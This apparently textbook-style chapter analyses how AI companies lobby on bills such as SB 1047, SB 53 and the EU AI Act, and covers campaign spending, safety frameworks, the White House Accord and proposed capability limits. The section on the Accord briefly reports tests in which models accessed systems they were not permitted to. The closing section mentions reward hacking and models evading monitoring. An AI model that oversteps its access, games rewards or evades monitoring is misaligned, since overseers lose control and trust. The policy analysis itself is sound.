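A usage policy binds one company and its customers, but a law also binds the company's competitors. When legislators propose an AI bill, a developer has to decide whether to support it, oppose it or ask for changes.

### From a new bill to a company position

Developers rarely publish how they reach a position. Their letters to legislators and the accounts of former staff suggest a process with five stages.

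1. Government affairs staff track new bills and find out who can change each one, and by when.
2. They send the text to colleagues. Lawyers look for new duties and liabilities, engineers work out what compliance would involve, and policy researchers judge whether the bill would reduce the risks it addresses.
3. Staff estimate what the bill would cost the company.
4. An executive chooses a position. The options include support, support if legislators amend the bill, silence and opposition.
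5. Staff promote the position through letters, meetings and coalitions. The company or its executives may also spend money on elections.

A letter about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, shows the second stage. Anthropic (2024) sent it on 23 July to the chair of the state Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which was about to amend the bill. Some of the objections needed an engineer's knowledge, such as that a training run can last months, so a developer can't describe every later test before the run begins. Others came from experience handling incidents or from reading the bill as a lawyer would. Anthropic's state and local policy lead signed this letter, and the chief executive signed the one sent to the governor a month later.

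The July letter gives no cost in dollars. Its only argument about cost is that safety plans are a reasonable burden for a company that can spend over $100 million training a model. An internal estimate would also have to cover staff time, delayed launches and the likely size of any penalties. It should include the effect on competitors too, because a rule that costs every developer the same hurts the company's position less than one its rivals can avoid. Policy researchers can ask for an estimate of the bill's benefits alongside these figures, since counting only costs will nearly always favour opposition.

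### Where a researcher's advice can be overruled

Policy researchers normally don't decide the company's position. Government affairs staff may say that a bill the researcher favours cannot pass, or that supporting it would lose the company an ally. Lawyers may warn that a sensible safety duty would also give people new grounds to sue. An executive may care more about a launch or a coalition. All of them may be right about their own subject, so a company can oppose a bill even when nobody there disputes the researcher's analysis of the risk.

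A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 surprised some longtime staff, who thought the bill was fairly light. Several of them signed an open letter supporting it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff they could sign. The former employee described a growing divide between researchers and an increasingly aggressive policy team. OpenAI replied that it relies on technical input when forming its positions. The account comes from one anonymous person and doesn't identify specific advice that an executive rejected, but it shows that staff could dissent publicly without changing the company's position.

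Employees had more success in 2026. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In May, staff challenged Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about its policy positions and political links. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI then dropped the bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. The timing suggests the complaints helped, although OpenAI may also have had political reasons to switch.

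A trade association can also undercut a company's position, because associations tend to oppose AI regulation and officials may take their view as the industry consensus. A researcher who persuades the company to support a bill should check what the company's trade associations are telling the same legislators.

### Seventeen interviews on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation towards private interests at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how it could happen in US policy on general-purpose AI. Under the paper's definition, a policy must harm the public interest and industry influence must have helped produce it, so successful lobbying for a good law doesn't count.

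The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and other researchers, and ten experts or groups from civil society, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and who was trying to influence it, then showed a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two resolved any disagreements.

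#### What capture would look like

Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and laws that put duties on the businesses using a model but not on its developer. Only three interviewees discussed the use of policy to affect competition, although large developers are often accused in AI debates of wanting heavy regulation to keep out smaller rivals.

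Some also worried that a law might favour one public goal too heavily, or that agencies would enforce AI rules as loosely as they had enforced older laws against technology companies. Nobody thought companies were trying to capture the structure of regulators, for example by limiting an agency's funding.

The interviewees named 14 goals for regulation, so they could easily have disagreed about whether a particular law harmed the public interest. Most did not believe that industry had already captured US AI policy.

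#### The channels and the remedies

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories whose research suits the company |
| Management of information | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses |
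| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to like-minded candidates |

These figures count the interviews in which a channel was treated as important. They don't measure how well it works. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some answers. Campaign donations ranked low in early 2024, before AI companies and investors began spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, and might rank higher now.

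Wei and colleagues mainly propose building expertise outside the industry. If governments and civil society had their own technical staff, and researchers had funding that didn't come from companies, officials could check what developers tell them. They also suggest disclosure of lobbying, stricter conflict-of-interest reviews for officials who move into industry, independent watchdogs, and access for civil society before a bill is drafted. Most interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough, and many saw no practical remedy for influence through status and friendship. The researchers call their proposals preliminary and did not test them.

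#### The case for listening to companies

Companies can reply that lawmakers need knowledge only developers have, and Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is desirable for this reason. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing where former senior officials, sent by a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employer. An official who ignores such witnesses may write an unworkable rule, but trusting them completely may mean accepting the company's interests along with its facts.

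The study deliberately left out cases in which industry influence benefits the public, so it cannot show how often lobbying improves a law. It is more useful for identifying channels of influence to watch than for measuring the harm they do.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act, 2022 to 2023

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, so developers had a strong interest in how legislators defined the term. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reconstructed OpenAI's lobbying from documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests.

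Three OpenAI staff first met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the staff were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official with knowledge of the meeting said they did not explain what good regulation would look like. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper with more specific requests.

| What OpenAI sought | Its argument | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
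|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | GPT-3 is not high-risk in itself, though some uses may be | No such label; a shorter list of duties for "foundation models" |
| Removal of an amendment on output that could pass for human work | It would catch OpenAI's models by accident, and labelling rules were enough | Amendment left out |
| Exceptions for some uses in education and employment | Drafting a job description or exam questions is not high-risk | Exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions |
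| Freedom to make safety updates quickly | A lengthy official assessment could delay them | Not reported |

OpenAI got most of what it wanted in this version, which still had to go through final negotiations. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so OpenAI's lobbying may have made little difference on that point. The employment and education exemption is better evidence of OpenAI's influence, because it closely matches the company's specific request.

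While these talks continued, Sam Altman was publicly asking for regulation. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the warning. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but resisted any attempt to make them a legal minimum.

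OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's aims. The white paper also contrasts less directly with Altman's testimony than it seems to. OpenAI wrote it eight months earlier, before releasing ChatGPT, and a company could consistently want licences for much more powerful systems but not for GPT-3. Altman's threat to leave Europe is harder to reconcile with his call for regulation, because he made both in the same month.

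### Two responses to California's SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to set up governance programmes before training such models, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The version that Anthropic criticised in July also created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance, and let the state seek large penalties before any harm had occurred.

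OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it threatened the growth of AI and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, as Nemitz (2026) recounts in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*. The company also reportedly paused plans for more office space in San Francisco while it pressed Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes OpenAI but allows that it may have objected to the details, or to a state regulating AI at all, rather than to the bill's general aims.

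Anthropic did not support the July version either, but it listed the changes that would win its support. Under those changes, developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a safety and security protocol, and be honest about following it. The state would not decide what the plan contained. If a catastrophe occurred, courts would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

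The company argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best. Its leaders had spent months writing its safety framework, but the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. The company also said that one reason to hold developers liable for what their customers do is that they can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from planning one on its machine.

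A serious weakness of relying on liability is that a company might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the possible harm would justify. Rules enforced in advance do not depend on how much money the company has left afterwards.

#### What changed in the text

The committee amended the bill in mid-August. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom with its view of the result.

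| What Anthropic requested | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Narrowed it substantially, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another state agency |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count towards liability | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Kept the checks |
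| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Kept a notice period that Anthropic considered too short |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Left protections that Anthropic considered too broad |

The evidence of influence is stronger here than in the European case. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns (Los Angeles Times, 2024). He also said that they addressed the core concerns of many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

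Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. This cautious letter was consistent with its position in July, when it had promised support only if legislators made all the changes it requested. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), both former OpenAI employees, disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests but preferred its approach to OpenAI's, which they called fearmongering.

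Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Meta and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed it, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered. Wiener had cut enforcement powers from the bill and received only qualified support in return. Before removing clauses a company dislikes, a legislator in the same position could ask the company to commit to a public endorsement.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

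By 2026 OpenAI had moved from opposing a state safety bill to promoting several. Lehane calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules that together work as a national standard while Congress fails to pass one. The company's three new state policy hires will work on this strategy. Curi reports that OpenAI has already influenced transparency laws in California and New York.

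Matching state laws are cheaper to follow than fifty different ones, and they protect people sooner than a federal law that may never pass. But changing a bill to match another state's law can also weaken it. New York's governor rewrote the state's RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, and Lehane praised the result. If OpenAI helps to write the first law and other states copy it, the company influences the law in states where it has hardly lobbied.

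SB 315 in Illinois is a counterexample because it goes further than OpenAI's first choice in that state. Gizmodo reports that Build American AI, an industry-linked nonprofit, supported an Illinois safety bill but criticised its requirement for outside audits of the most capable models.

### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

Build American AI belongs to the Leading the Future network, which favours light federal regulation. The network's core is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its main opponent in 2026 was Public First, which supports stricter rules.

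| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Major donors | Greg and Anna Brockman; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the success rates are not comparable.

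Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to Leading the Future by the end of June, according to Fearn (2026). Federal records show that Anthropic provided about half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political arm, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic also spent more than OpenAI on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, $3.53 million against $2.22 million, according to Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion piece critical of the industry. Even people who welcome Anthropic's aims have reason to ask how much influence a private company ought to buy.

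Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost his primary in June. He thought Leading the Future had announced its campaign against him early to frighten other legislators. Such deterrence would be hard to measure, since it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. The defeat also hurt the network by mobilising supporters of AI safety.

Money did not guarantee a candidate's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network concentrated on primaries, where it expected to influence candidates' views more. Both sides largely withdrew from directly supporting candidates in general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech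 a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

#### OpenAI's statement on political advocacy

On 1 June OpenAI tried to distance itself from its president's donations. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no political committee funded by employees. It adds that OpenAI does not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations".

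The statement omits Lehane's role in setting up the network. He has said he gave advice at the start but is no longer involved. A month before the statement, Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI has provided any money.

Leamer may have been referring loosely to Brockman's personal donation. Leamer's message is evidence of how someone inside the network saw its backers, but it does not prove that OpenAI paid. The statement may therefore be accurate about the company's money but incomplete about its executives' influence.

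### What employees' donations show

Some OpenAI employees donated their own money to the other side. Fearn reports that seven gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Transformer's election tracker also lists 19 employee contributions to Wiener's congressional campaign, totaling $53,050, and 18 to Bores, totaling $50,000. Brockman's $12.5 million was about 120 times the combined contributions to Wiener and Bores.

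Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees had sided with Bores, while Anthropic's staff gave in line with their executives. The donations are good evidence of strong dissent at OpenAI, because the donors spent their own money and most federal donations are public. It is hard to tell from them how common that dissent is, because few employees donate, one person can make several contributions, and those who agree with the company have less reason to give.

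Employee dissent seems to have had some effect. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but backed out after heavy criticism from employees following Bores's defeat. The $25 million was more than 100 times what the seven employees had given to Guardrails Alliance. By objecting, employees may have changed more spending than they could have matched with their own donations.

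### Lehane's agenda for 2028

On 4 November, the day after the midterms, Lehane published an essay called "2028: The AI Election". Jolyen, in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*, divides it into five subjects:

- safety and human oversight
- taxation and a share in the economic gains
- child protection and preparation for work
- affordability
- American competitiveness

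Lehane calls for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and a way to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, also included risk assessments and a way to shut systems down. In 2025, OpenAI's agenda had focused on faster development and fewer regulatory obstacles, according to Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center, OpenAI cambia registro*.

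Public opinion gave OpenAI a reason to change its tone. Qazinform's *The AI debate is about to change* reports that, in polling cited in the essay, 53% of voters wanted AI development to continue with stronger safeguards and 24% wanted a pause. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned whether OpenAI would support strict rules in practice and argued that the agenda would not prevent technology companies from keeping most of the economic gains.

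Lehane had also sent a private memo to about six possible presidential candidates. According to DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*, he warned that Democrats in particular could end up on the wrong side of the debate if they opposed AI infrastructure. If the United States lost its lead to China, he wrote, that opposition could become the equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. The memo is consistent with the public essay, which also defends data centres, but it makes the political threat more explicit.

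This is agenda-setting, the channel that Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned most often. Some politicians may welcome it. Before the 2026 midterms, Lehane wrote in *How to Win as an AI Populist* that a growing number of candidates in those elections had asked him what their AI agenda should be.

### How outsiders can check for consistency

Outsiders can compare a company's public statements with its letters to officials, the amendments it seeks, the money it spends and its own practices. Some of this evidence becomes public late. For example, the public learned of OpenAI's European white paper nine months after the company sent it. Lobbying reports and donation records appear more regularly, but they do not cover nonprofits that keep their donors secret.

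| Evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Supports strong safety standards and rigorous testing (2026) | Supports more government oversight of AI (2026) |
| Letter to officials | General-purpose systems are not high-risk in themselves (2022) | SB 1047 needs substantial changes (2024) |
| Amendment sought | Fewer systems under the AI Act's strictest duties | Less enforcement before harm, more liability afterwards |
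| Money | No company donations to super PACs, but $25 million from its president and his wife | About $40 million to Public First's political arm |
| Own practice | Let outside reviewers examine its safeguards in 2026 | Removed its general commitment to pause in 2026 |

The comparison is fairest when the items concern the same issue and date from about the same time. The difference between OpenAI's 2022 letter and its 2026 statement may reflect a real change of mind, as its endorsement of SB 315 suggests. A company's support for a burdensome rule that it might still be able to block is better evidence of such a change than a general essay. Nathan Calvin, an advocate who has often criticised OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that its April proposals on auditing and incident reporting were a real improvement, but he also pointed to the lobbying by Leading the Future.

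Anthropic's case shows why a company's position on a bill should also be compared with its own practice. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to let developers choose what their safety plans contained, so that they could learn and improve. In 2026 it used the same freedom under its voluntary framework to drop its general commitment to pause. The law Anthropic had proposed would have required it to publish the change, and a court might have held the weaker plan against it after a catastrophe, but the state could not have made it keep the commitment.

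## Turning company practice into law and industry standards

A year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a law much closer to what Anthropic had requested in 2024. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before any law required one, so California was largely making an existing practice compulsory.

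### From company practice to legal duty

Rules on AI often develop in four steps:

1. A company adopts a practice.
2. Rivals copy it.
3. Governments ask the wider industry to promise it voluntarily.
4. A law requires it.

Competition for staff helps explain why companies copy their rivals' practices. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own impression, and Mowshowitz cautions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance.

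Governments have their own reasons to copy company practice. Officials with few technical staff can start from a text that a company has already tried, and companies that already comply have little reason to oppose the resulting rule.

The first three steps can take less than three weeks. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to posts reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). On 29 September the White House Accord asked companies to use outside auditors, a looser version of the idea. By the end of November Amodei was proposing a law to require embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

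The first version of a rule tends to last because companies hire staff and set up systems to comply with it, and other governments copy its wording to avoid imposing conflicting duties. Anyone who wants a different rule then has to show that it is worth the cost of changing those systems and laws. The company that wrote the first version benefits, because complying with a rule modelled on its own practice costs it less than it costs a rival that works differently.

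The same company also loses control of the framework's text. It can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever its own procedures allow, but once a law requires it to follow the framework, a judge may decide what an ambiguous clause means, and legislators can add deadlines and penalties the company did not want.

### The safety framework's path, 2023 to 2026

| Text | Copied from companies | Added | Enforceable |
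|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Red teaming and public reports on models | Marking of AI-generated audio and images | Nothing directly |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Safety frameworks with thresholds | A deadline, and a promise to stop if safeguards fall short | Nothing directly |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Frameworks, thresholds and reports on each model | Named risks, outside evaluators, incident deadlines | The AI Act's duties, with fines since August 2026 |
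| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Published frameworks and system cards | Reports to the state on incidents and internal use | Following one's own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | California's version | Faster incident reports and a new state office | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, from January 2027 |

#### Voluntary promises in Washington and Seoul

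Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made the 2023 commitments at the White House. No developer had yet published a safety framework, and the commitments contained only some of what those frameworks later included, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased models from theft. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. There is little sign that the government obtained anything the companies strongly opposed. The commitments had no penalties of their own, though a consumer protection agency might have treated a broken promise as deceptive.

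At the Seoul summit the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. This extended the practice to companies that had not adopted it on their own, including Meta, Amazon and xAI. Each company could still set its own thresholds.

The Seoul text was stricter than much of what followed. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic signed, but in February 2026 it removed its general commitment to pause. Its new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, but the governments that obtained the promise had no way to enforce it.

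#### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting about a thousand participants, explains how to do this. Its safety chapter resembles companies' own frameworks. Under it, developers define risk levels in advance, set safeguards for each level and produce a report on every model.

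The code leaves fewer decisions to companies than earlier texts did. It names four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation, which many company frameworks left out. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

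Google and Meta criticised drafts of the code in early 2025, objecting to outside testing among other things. Google later signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

The code also changed who reads the framework. Signatories give the full text to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish more than a summary. The regulator therefore learns more than it would from a public document, while journalists and outside researchers may learn less.

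#### California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state does not approve a company's framework or judge whether its thresholds are sensible, but the company breaks the law if it does not follow the framework. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Several features of SB 53 match Anthropic's requests on SB 1047. Companies choose the content of their plans, and they have 15 days to report most serious incidents, as Anthropic had asked. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill, which Anthropic endorsed.

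These ideas also came from an expert group that Newsom commissioned after his veto, which recommended transparency rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, now runs global affairs at Anthropic but did not work there at the time.

OpenAI got less of what it wanted. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 contains no such general exemption. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, though more narrowly than SB 1047 would have.

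New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill than California's. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the idea of active state supervision, through an office in the Department of Financial Services. Within three months, California's text had become the starting point, and New York's legislators had to justify each departure from it.

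These laws bind the companies that inspired them, but only to the commitments in the document each company writes to comply. At Anthropic, that document is separate from the main safety policy. To make a company's stronger promises enforceable, officials would have to require the compliance document to include every safety commitment the company makes elsewhere.

### How an early number survived

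A threshold for computing power is the clearest example of early wording that persisted. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any known model had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 1047 had already used the same number, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act later used it to define a "frontier model".

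SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations may now exclude many of the models it was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If Kaplan's figure counts everything the law counts, including later rounds of training, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report for most of those releases.

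Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, and training one larger model is enough to make it a frontier developer. But a company that wanted to disclose less could use the gap in the definitions. California's technology department must recommend updates to them each year starting in 2027, though only legislators can adopt the changes.

### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

The White House returned to voluntary promises in 2026, when President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the lunch that day but did not sign, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

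The Accord sets out four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes in detail. Large banks manage risk in a similar way, with one group running the controls and others checking them.

| Layer | What companies already did | What the Accord would add |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | Safety frameworks and monitoring, with gaps that the 2026 incidents exposed | An explicit duty to stop models from hacking other systems |
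| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Little public evidence of it | A new function at many companies |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Reviews by METR and others at OpenAI and Anthropic, on terms agreed with each company | The same expectation for all six |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | OpenAI's foundation had one; Anthropic had one by its November listing | A direct line from the auditors to directors |

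The second layer could change the most, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored gave internal auditors no role. The first layer is more familiar, but its clause on hacking addresses recent failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed tests in which models accessed systems they were not supposed to.

The third layer describes audits as "independent" but doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see or who reads the result, and an audit's reliability depends on these conditions. When METR reviewed Anthropic, for instance, Anthropic decided what to redact.

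The fourth layer would be a weaker check at Meta or xAI, where the founder can replace the board, than at Anthropic.

No company faces a penalty for ignoring the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry. According to Görgen, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify any, and no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The Accord therefore provides for less reporting to government than SB 53, under which companies already report serious incidents to California.

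The Accord may still matter as a template for legislation. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. If Congress does so, it will probably start from the Accord's wording on auditors and board committees. Policy staff who think that wording is too weak or too burdensome have the best chance of changing it before companies build departments around it.

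### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Representatives of three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already begun similar talks. According to Görgen, they have met since July 2026 to design a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without a government supervisor.

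The idea for an AI standards body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called in July for a US organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

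The three AI companies' proposed body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Most firms that sell securities to the American public must belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. By contrast, the AI companies have not said what powers their body would have, and nothing requires developers to join.

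The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and Altman told OpenAI employees that the developers would have to create the body without the government. The lack of government oversight therefore reflects political failure at least as much as a wish to avoid supervision. It is still a serious weakness, because a member that disliked a ruling could leave. Rivals that agree to delay products may also breach competition law, a risk that government supervision could reduce.

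Other companies object to the project itself. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. He could sign the Accord without changing his position, since all four of its layers operate separately within each company. Decentralisation has an advantage, because a mistaken common standard would spread the same error to every developer. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere had the lowest score in the study by Stelling and colleagues, so it has its own reasons to resist strict standards.

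According to well-sourced reporting, the Authority is planned but not yet operating. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had approached two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it, and had not decided whether it would test models itself. Its relationship to the Accord was also unclear. Some online reports treat the Authority as already launched, so readers should look for an announcement from the companies, a legal charter and a named chief executive before relying on those reports.

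The staff who design the Authority can determine much of how it works through routine clauses. The Authority would be harder for the founding companies to control if most of its board members came from outside the industry, if its funding were fixed several years ahead, or if it had to publish its decisions, but those companies have to agree to the clauses.

### Competing proposals for limits on capability

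In late 2026, before either company had a rule to protect, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly over what a standards body should measure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pre-training. The model reads a text it has not seen and gives a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, before seeing it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

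loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, so lower scores are better. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki argued the measure could "inform shared safety standards" and published OpenAI's own figures, although they would help competitors.

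On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned the measure into a broader proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what models do, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI argued that careful developers would otherwise fall behind, and cited its own September pause. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

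#### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) shared Anthropic's figures in return and offered to collaborate. He considered pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. IT之家 reported the capability scores below, which come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results.

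| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that prohibited any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pre-training might push them towards more reinforcement learning. Poorly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

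He preferred a combination of measures, including capability benchmarks run after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. He also recommended embedded outside auditors and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

#### What a perplexity limit could achieve

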